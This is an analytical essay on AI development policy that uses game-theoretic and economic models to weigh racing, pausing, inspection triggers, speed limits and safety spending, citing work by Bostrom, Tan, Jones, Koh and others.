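In the race game, take x = 0.25, A − B = 60 and q × L = 3. The agreement with inspections is stable only while the chance that AGI arrives before anyone catches a cheat is below 20%, because 0.2 × 0.25 × 60 = 3. Nobody can observe that chance directly, but governments could estimate it by holding drills to see how long inspectors take to find a hidden training run, then comparing the result with how fast AI is improving. They might agree now to double the number of inspections once their estimate reaches 10%. If they waited until it reached 20%, the agreement might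 collapse while they were still negotiating.

The planned response matters as much as the trigger. If the plan were for both countries to start racing when the estimate reached 10%, each would prepare to race from the beginning. An agreement to inspect more often doesn't create that incentive.

Triggers cause problems if they are too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Mengesha (2026) warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Keeping the indicators up to date also takes money and skilled staff, and without these an early-warning system is reduced to occasional checks.

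### How far this has gone for AI

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues wrote that testing capabilities across many futures "has yet to be applied seriously to AI". Their study is a small pilot on how governments should prepare for AI crises, not how fast AI should advance.

They built a library of scenarios for four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each threat they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination. They then asked which government capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use or getting the right institutions to act together, would help in each scenario.

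Five decision rules mostly ranked capabilities similarly. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted a capability only when it was decisive enough to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system met it in 32%, the highest score. If the overall pattern holds, a government could start work on coordination before deciding how cautious to be.

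The evidence is still too limited to rely on, because the research team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. But the finding that 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute in some loss-of-control scenarios deserves a larger study, because it means that a government with most of them might be little better off than one with none.

Mengesha's earlier paper is about what happens when prevention fails. AI companies have published the danger levels at which they will add safeguards or hold back a model, but they say little about how they would respond to each other in a crisis. He proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each participant would say what would make it act, what it would do and what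 resources it had set aside. It might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

Such a registry would expose gaps and contradictions before a crisis, although Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they couldn't or didn't intend to carry out. He thinks a global registry is unrealistic for now because rivals don't trust each other enough to reveal their thresholds, so he would start with domestic or bilateral ones.

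Neither study compares racing with caution. The RAND game or Gan's simulation could be a starting model for that comparison, but someone would have to run many strategies through it, using inputs that both sides of the dispute consider plausible.

### Resilience as a way to compete

Some measures might help a country whether it races or not. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience to AI accidents can be a competitive advantage. He borrows a distinction between a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to benefit from using it. Accidents, misuse and social disruption reduce those benefits, so a country that develops advanced AI second may still gain the most over time if it loses the least to them.

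Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but its costs range from small to nearly catastrophic. In the two middle cases, he imagines a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the winner's. The runner-up eventually overtakes the winner if benefits slightly exceed costs. If costs are slightly higher than benefits, the winner keeps declining while the runner-up makes a small gain.

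This depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. Suppose AI brings each country 100 points a year and the winner starts five years early. If the winner's costs are 90 a year, it gains 10 a year and the runner-up gains 14.5, so the runner-up catches up about 11 years after it starts. If the winner's costs are only 20, it gains 80 a year and the runner-up gains 81, so catching up takes 400 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI causes little harm. He also assumes that the winner can't use its head start to shut others out.

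His suggestions include limiting how fast AI agents can act, keeping power grids and communications able to run without AI, and having emergency services rehearse for AI accidents. These measures are good candidates for a robust strategy because they don't require anyone to slow down development, and many would be useful in other emergencies.

The effect of resilience on a race is harder to predict. If resilience makes second place more valuable, A − B shrinks and joint caution becomes easier to sustain. But resilience may also lower L by making a catastrophe less damaging, and halving L doubles the break-even chance. A country that feels well protected from accidents could become more willing to race. Jackson sets aside extreme outcomes such as extinction, and says that his argument isn't a case against prevention.

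### Who chooses the futures?

Robust decision making lets people postpone arguing about probabilities, but they still have to choose which futures to test. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was skewed towards it. In the 81-future test, the agreement without inspections is stable in 65% of futures. Leaving out every future with L = 10,000 would lower that figure to 50%, while leaving out those with L = 100 instead would raise it to 81%.

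Analysts can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which features they will vary, as Mengesha and colleagues did, and by letting critics add futures of their own. They can also search outside the original set for cases where the favoured strategy fails. These steps do not make the choice neutral, and Mengesha and colleagues call even giving every scenario equal weight "a stance".

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related worry, that a measure of robustness may implicitly be a probability. Saying that an agreement is stable in 65% of futures sounds very much like saying that it has a 65% chance of holding. They think there may be an answer. One partial answer is to report when the agreement fails instead of a percentage. Anyone can check that it usually fails when q × L is 3 or less, without deciding how likely such values are.

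### Rivals who read the plan

Unlike a storm, a rival may change its strategy after seeing a government's plan. If the United States announced that it would speed up AI development whenever a Chinese model passed a certain size, Chinese companies could train models just below the limit or hide the larger ones. A test that holds the rival's behaviour fixed would leave out these responses.

The remedy is to include the rival's response in the model as one of its relationships. Robalino and Lempert did something similar by simulating consumers who responded to policy and changed the economy in turn. Rivals are harder to model than consumers, who may adjust to a tax but have no reason to make the whole policy fail. An analyst should therefore test several kinds of rival, including one that copies restraint, one that ignores it and one that exploits it.

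Secrecy would prevent a rival from exploiting a plan, but the rival may prepare for the worst if it can't tell what would make the other side race. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less when they didn't know where the danger threshold was, even though they preferred to cooperate.

### What counts as good enough

*Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that produces a good enough outcome in the widest set of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, *What Makes A Good Decision?*, 2011). Somebody has to decide what is good enough, although the word "robust" can make the choice sound like a technical finding.

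In the race game, suppose a result is acceptable if a country loses no more than 5 points compared with joint caution without inspections. The agreement with inspections meets this standard in all 81 futures, and the one without them meets it in 78. A small change in the standard, to a limit of 1 point, reverses the recommendation. The agreement without inspections then meets it in 62 futures, and the one with them meets it in none because the inspections alone subtract 2 points.

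Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one, taking robustness into account. They suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the one with the most marks wins. Here the options would be the candidates and the possible futures would be the voters. The comparison makes settling for good enough easier to defend, but leaves open what should count as acceptable in each future and how many votes each kind of future should get.

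Supporters of modelling reply that every strategy involves value judgements and that a model can at least reveal them. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* supports this view, arguing that models can make trade-offs more transparent. Models do this only if analysts publish results for several standards. An official who sees the 5-point and 1-point results side by side can tell that the disagreement is over whether a small, certain loss is worth accepting to avoid a rare but much larger one.

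## Setting the pace of development

A government that wants to adapt to new evidence has to be careful about steps it can't undo. It can tighten or loosen a limit on AI development every year, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or a method that rival companies have copied. The risk of an irreversible mistake can be a reason to wait even when going ahead looks worthwhile on balance.

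### What waiting is worth

In this example with invented numbers, a government planning for two years can allow a powerful AI system now or decide in a year. The system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A safe system brings 10 points of benefit a year. A dangerous one does 30 points of net harm a year, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use.

If a year of testing would show for certain whether the system was dangerous, waiting would score higher than allowing the system now. Allowing it now scores 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4. A government that waited would allow only a safe system and would score 0.8 × 10 = 8, because it would give up 8 points of expected benefit in the first year but avoid 12 points of expected harm. A government that asked only whether the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm would go ahead now, because 4 is above zero.

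If the government learned nothing during the year and then allowed the system anyway, waiting would score only 2. The difference between 8 and 2 is the value of being able to refuse a dangerous system. More generally, if testing catches a dangerous system with probability d and never flags a safe one as dangerous, waiting scores 2 + 6d, which beats going ahead now if d is above one third. Anyone proposing a pause should therefore say what people would learn during it and how likely they are to learn it in time.

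Waiting is also less attractive if the government can reverse its decision. If it could withdraw a dangerous system after the first year, allowing the system now would score 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, which is better than waiting. A company that keeps a model on its own servers and can switch it off has a better case for moving quickly than one that publishes the model for anyone to copy.

### Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

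The example assumes that testing can reveal a danger before anyone uses the system. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a similar assumption in a model of how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. If the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and one that will happen takes five years on average to appear, the chance falls to 8% after five years without one and 3% after ten.

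Some sectors that adopt early will not be able to switch back after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after learning that the models harmed their students. It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least harm. Under relatively weak conditions, adoption should speed up only once people are fairly sure no disaster is coming.

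Their most surprising result is that it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that the harm grows with the technology's capability and, in the main case, exceeds its benefits once a disaster has happened. With a discount rate of 6%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 point a year and grows by 3% a year has a present value of 1 / (0.06 − 0.03) = 33 points. If it grows by 5% a year, the present value is 100 points. The benefits grow in the same way, but a short delay loses only a small part of them, while a disaster could cause the whole permanent loss. The result can reverse in the early years, when faster improvement may justify adopting the technology sooner.

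Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn about harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harms only by deploying AI, and wider deployment makes discovery more likely. A year without observed harms is therefore no evidence that a system is safe if nobody used it during that year.

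The next table applies both assumptions to the two-year example. It shows how much of the economy should use the system in the first year, with the resulting score in brackets. When only deployment reveals the danger, the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that uses the system.

| | Nobody can withdraw the system | The government can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting reveals the danger** | None (8) | All (10) |
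| **Only deployment reveals the danger** | Two thirds (4.7) | All (10) |

If nobody can withdraw the system, the government should wait when waiting would provide information and otherwise deploy widely. The two-thirds figure is a compromise, because wider use makes a discovery more likely but leaves more of the economy stuck with whatever people discover.

Even if a more pessimistic government can withdraw the system, its best choice depends on whether it can learn about the danger by waiting or only by deploying. Suppose it thinks the chance of danger is 30%. Deploying now has an expected loss of 2 points in the first year. If the government can learn only by deploying, it should still go ahead, because what it learns raises its expected score over two years to 5. But if waiting would reveal the danger, it should wait, which gives an expected score of 7.

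Neither assumption fits every danger. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which depend on how millions of people use AI and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. His argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that people could not survive or reverse, because deployment would reveal the danger too late. But waiting may not reveal much about loss of control either if, as Amodei argues, some of the evidence appears only in stronger models. Companies would have to build those models to study them, but would not have to release them.

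### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Its model has two axes, time and the level of the technology, where a higher level can mean wider deployment or further development. A company learns by raising the level and by letting time pass at the current level, but it can never lower the level. Some evidence, such as a side effect that takes years of use to appear, requires both a high level and enough time.

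A regulator wants to steer a company that is keener on the technology than the public is, because the company bears only part of the harm or captures a large share of the gains. The company may also know more about the danger than the regulator. The regulator can't tell how much the company knows or how keen it is, so it looks for the rule whose worst case is least bad.

That rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the level of the technology, and the company can go up to the cap without paying any tax or penalty. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own evidence. The cap can rise quickly after reassuring evidence and may not rise at all after worrying evidence.

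In the two-year example, if a year of testing would reveal any danger, the cap is zero in the first year and rises to full deployment in the second if the test result is good. Suppose the company bears only a third of the harm. Without a cap, it would deploy immediately, because it would expect 12 points from deploying immediately (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20) and 8 from waiting.

In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator can then do no better than control the technology directly, which is worth 8 points to the public, so no rule can guarantee more than 8. The speed limit guarantees 8 because the public never loses when the company chooses to stay below the cap. A company that bears a third of the harm will refuse a one-year deployment only if it puts the danger above 50%. The public would want it to stop at 25%, so any evidence that persuades the company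 to stop is more than enough to justify stopping.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among rules with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator will always want to keep. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, such as one that promises the company a bonus for reaching the cap. But a company with worrying private evidence might then push on to collect the bonus, so the regulator would do better to cancel it when the time came. A company that expected this might change its behaviour in advance. An adaptive speed limit avoids the problem because it already follows what the regulator would choose after each new piece of evidence. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.

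These results make a good case for the form of a speed limit, but they don't determine how fast AI should advance. The guarantee protects a regulator against misjudging the company but not against misjudging the danger. The regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful and a value for that harm, and people dispute both under deep uncertainty. An official who started with a 5% probability of harm would set a much higher cap than one who started with 50%. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

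The model's most important omission is a rival state. It has one regulator and one company, so when the regulator stops the company, development stops too. In reality, an American regulator could hold every American company at one level while a Chinese company moved to the next. The public would face the irreversible step anyway, and the regulator would have no control over how carefully the Chinese company took it.

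### How a rival erodes the value of waiting

In the two-year example, even a fairly small chance that a rival will go first can remove the reason to wait. Suppose a government that waits faces a probability r that a rival will deploy an equally risky system at the start of the first year. The rival keeps all the benefits if its system is safe, but both countries suffer if it is dangerous. If the rival goes first, the government's expected value is −0.2 × 60 = −12. The expected value of waiting is therefore 8(1 − r) − 12r = 8 − 20r, which is better than going ahead only if r is below 20%.

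If the government thinks the rival's system has a 40% chance of being dangerous, waiting is better only if r is below 12.5%. A government that distrusts its rival's safety standards therefore has a reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and shows that it grows with the severity of a catastrophe. The countries most afraid of AI may race hardest, each believing that it would be the safer winner, though they can't all be right.

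Tan's "suicide region" describes how much option value is left when the rival is certain to go ahead. In the model, the chance that AGI is safe after t years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt). If λ is 0.4 a year, that chance is about 80% after four years and 96% after eight. Suppose a country can deploy AGI after four years at a cost of 10, the prize is worth 40, and each country would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The deploying country's expected payoff is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18. Its rival's is −40, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe without a chance at the prize.

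If neither country deployed, both would score 0, and if one could safely wait another four years before deploying, it could expect about 20. But a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy expects −18 if it deploys first and −40 if it doesn't, so it deploys first. With these numbers, deployment has a negative expected value whenever the prize is below 62.5, but a country will still deploy to preempt its rival if the prize is above 12.5. Raising the loss from a catastrophe from 200 to 1,000 raises the first threshold to 262.5 and leaves the second at 12.5, so greater danger widens the range of prizes for which a country deploys despite a negative expected value.

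Companies may face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race to reach AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

Tan's formulas compare deploying first with coming second at a single moment. They don't calculate the best date to deploy, which Tan leaves to future research, so they can't show how much option value remains when a rival is two years behind instead of two days. Tan suggests that reliable monitoring would restore some of that value, because a leader that could see its rival was years away from AGI would have no reason to rush. But the same monitoring could cause panic near the end of the race if the follower saw that the leader was almost ready and deployed an unsafe system to avoid losing.

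### When slowing down lowers the total risk

Even without a rival, slower development isn't always safer. Some of the danger, called the state hazard, comes from having a capable system, which criminals can misuse or steal every year that it exists. The step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and notes that another philosopher, Toby Ord, prefers the term "transition risk" for the step hazard.

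Slower development adds state hazard because developers spend longer at each level. It lowers the total risk only if the extra time reduces the step hazard by more than it adds in state hazard. In the table below, the state hazard is 1% a year, and the step to the next level carries a 4% risk if developers take one year over it. The risks are small enough to add together.

| Years at each level | State hazard | Total if time doesn't make the step safer | Total if doubling the time halves the step hazard |
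|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| **2** | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| **4** | 4% | 8% | 5% |

If taking more time doesn't make the step safer, developers should move as fast as they can. If doubling the time halves the step hazard, two years at each level is best, and four years is no safer than one. With a state hazard of only 0.25% a year, four years per level would be best, and with no state hazard, slower would always be safer.

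A permanent stop avoids all future step hazards but leaves the state hazard in place. If that hazard were 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would be 63%. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier economic models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if a risky technology already exists, further development can lower the danger because it may produce technical solutions sooner, and because it makes people richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

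According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), fast growth can also be dangerous. Bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the total transition risk unchanged if each experiment is as risky as before. But growth raises that risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, as in the last column of the table. Some growth is still best as long as there is any state risk.

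This is a strong argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one for an AI race. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology, including those that make people safer. A race would speed up AI capability while companies and governments spent less effort on safety. Their conclusion also depends on how large the state hazard is now. If today's AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a pause of a year or two adds little state hazard from AI, although people would still face nuclear weapons and pandemics without whatever help better AI might have given.

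The state hazard will probably rise as AI becomes more capable, so the timing of a slowdown matters too. A one-year pause adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk when the state hazard is 0.1%, and 3 points when it is 3%. To be worthwhile, the later pause must therefore reduce the risk of the next step by thirty times as many percentage points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) bases its model of pacing on safety productivity, which is how much safer a year of research can make a step.

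### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that most discussions leave out the greatest harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might be able to reverse ageing and cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die in the operation but will die of the disease without it, so waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only for a while.

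His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption, and would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

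Few people want to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom's other models calculate how long to wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and k the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. To maximise life expectancy, society should launch when the danger has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k). The table uses Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a danger that starts at 50% and falls by a fixed percentage each year.

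| Annual fall in the danger | Best delay | Danger at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | None | 50% |
| **10%** | 9.4 years | 19% |
| **50%** | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| **90%** | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays are best when safety research is moderately productive, as Bostrom also finds. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait with almost no gain in safety, and if it is extremely productive, a short wait is enough. Discounting future years of life also makes longer delays better, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that people are impatient to reach it.

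In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of these cases, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. When he adds safety tests during the pause, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests add option value, but, as Bostrom points out, only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

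The models probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. A constant annual death rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies that 2.5% of people die every year. The actual figure is 62 million people, or about 0.75% of the world's population, since most people alive today are not yet old. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best delay in the second row of the table would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. The true figure would be in between, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

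Better medicine could also reduce the number of deaths during a long delay. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years would today. The case for hurrying therefore depends partly on whether ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, can make progress against ageing.

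### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and says the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Bostrom could reply that his models already include that risk. Much of the dispute is about probabilities. By Bostrom's arithmetic, someone who puts the danger above 97% and thinks safety research can't reduce it would never launch. The pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose call for a global ban Bostrom criticises, are close to that view of the danger.

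The choice of whose lives to count is a deeper problem. Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which considers only people who already exist, so his models count extinction as the loss of those people's remaining years and give no weight to later generations. If humanity could instead last another million years and future people mattered equally, a ten-year delay would use up 0.001% of that time. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this impersonal perspective, even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction.

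In the forum version of the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he planned an analysis from the impersonal perspective but set it aside, and that the best timeline overall depends on factors he left out. A reply in the paper's LessWrong discussion adds that living people also care about their families. Parents who want their children to have long and happy lives have a reason to wait, while people with elderly parents have a reason to hurry.

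People who accept the person-affecting view will also disagree about timing. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy 25-year-old can accept a longer delay. A government that used his models would have to decide how to weigh these interests, and probably the lives of foreigners too.

His advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause is hardest to follow in a race. The pause would come when AGI was ready to deploy, which is when each country in Tan's model has the strongest reason to go first. A company that reached AGI two months ahead of its rivals could pause for the first few weeks, when safety progress would be rapid, but it couldn't pause for the following year without losing its lead unless its rivals also waited.

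## Deciding how much to invest in safety

Waiting makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time for safety research. That research needs chips, money and skilled people that a company could otherwise use to build a stronger model before its rivals do. A company that takes more care bears all the losses from going slower but shares the protection with everyone, so competing companies tend to invest too little in safety.

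### How a race wears away precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this tradeoff as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

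Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its AI will be more dangerous if it wins. The more teams there are, the less likely each is to win, so each has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. In equilibrium, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would each choose the maximum safety level of 1, but five teams would each choose only 0.4.

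The next table applies the formulas for all three information cases with µ = 2. It gives the chance of a disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

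More teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. More surprisingly, so does information about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest only has to stay ahead of the second, and its safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by the level of enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

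However, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than skimping on safety. With µ at 5, an enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Information can also help when capability matters less and enmity is low. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, telling each team the other's capability lowers the chance of a disaster from 78% to 67%.

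Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and mergers between teams. Their model is better at showing the direction of these changes' effects than their size. It leaves out safety research by one team that others could use, and it assumes that a team can only become safer by slowing down.

### When it is dangerous to know about rivals

The highest score always wins in that model, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 2, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

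More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also determines whether information about rivals helps. States may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but they may abandon most of their precautions if they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger in a very decisive race, so public information is riskier than private information. In the main illustration, private information becomes the riskier of the two when decisiveness falls below about 6.

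Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident about what a bomb required. The United States later went ahead with the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The history fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the world war would also explain the haste and secrecy.

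An AI race would be highly decisive if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a permanent one. In that case, companies that publish their progress, as OpenAI plans to do with perplexity, might learn that they are almost level and cut corners. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds in a model of two racing firms that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A company that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is exploiting its restraint. Companies that disclose their capabilities should therefore also agree on what they will do if they turn out to be close.

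The loser's precautions may matter too, since its systems can also do damage before the race ends. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the danger is outside its control. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or the other's capability. By the formula for this case, each chooses a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless both would have taken every precaution anyway.

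### The number of companies and their resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues trace the same pressure to how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

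In an invented example, three companies have 40 units of computing power each and spend half on speed, leaving 60 units in total for safety. If six companies had 20 units each and spent 70% on speed, only 36 units would be left for safety, even though the industry's total computing power would be the same.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI more dangerous only above the critical market size, where companies race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. In smaller markets, more resources make AGI safer. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. If this is right, restricting chips could sometimes make a concentrated industry less safe. A government that encouraged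 mergers would also have to prevent the remaining companies from abusing their power.

Other ways to change the incentives include binding commitments by companies, a cautious public project that competes with them, and liability. Tan argues that liability could deter a company from deploying an unsafe system even if the company has no reason to fear a lawsuit over human extinction. The same flaw could instead cause a smaller disaster, which the company would have to pay for.

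### What society should be willing to spend

Companies' incentives explain why they might spend too little on safety, but not how much would be enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates the best amount to spend for a society that will develop AI in any case.

American regulators value a life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

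In his model, society should keep spending until a further dollar would do as much good as ordinary consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where δ is the risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

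In the baseline of the full calculation, society should spend much more, 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year. This would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The baseline assumes that the risk arrives once, after ten years, that research could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
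|---|---|
| **None** | 15.8 |
| **The risk is 0.5%** | 8.3 |
| **The risk is 2%** | 23.2 |
| **Research can remove at most 20% of the risk** | 5.9 |
| **A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk** | 7.2 |
| **A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk** | 12.5 |
| **One future generation also counts** | 29.5 |

Spending peaks when research is moderately effective, for much the same reason as the best delay in Bostrom's model.

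Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of research, the value of life and the time available. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or research hardly reduced it. If research were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, spending nothing would be best.

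These percentages are too uncertain to use as a budget. Jones had no data on how effective safety spending is, so he tried a wide range of values and treated each as equally likely in the simulations. The model also assumes that researchers could use enormous sums productively, which seems doubtful in a small field. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones says he can't name the exact right number. Still, he makes a good case that society should spend far more if safety research works reasonably well, even if only people alive today count.

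### Promising a risk limit and a deadline

Companies can also invest in safety by giving it more of their computing power or more time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, listed four ways to slow the American frontier in August 2026:

- A temporary pause, with all computing power going to customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for particular uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
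- A lag of, for example, nine months before a company can use a new model for AI research.
- A limit on existential risk, such as 1% per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the hazard and a deadline for each advance, meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. The answer depends on how productive safety research is. If it achieves very little, the regulator must either break the cap or miss the deadline.

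The numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A rival would need about another year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay. These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and many people would dispute them. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although not for the same 18-month period.

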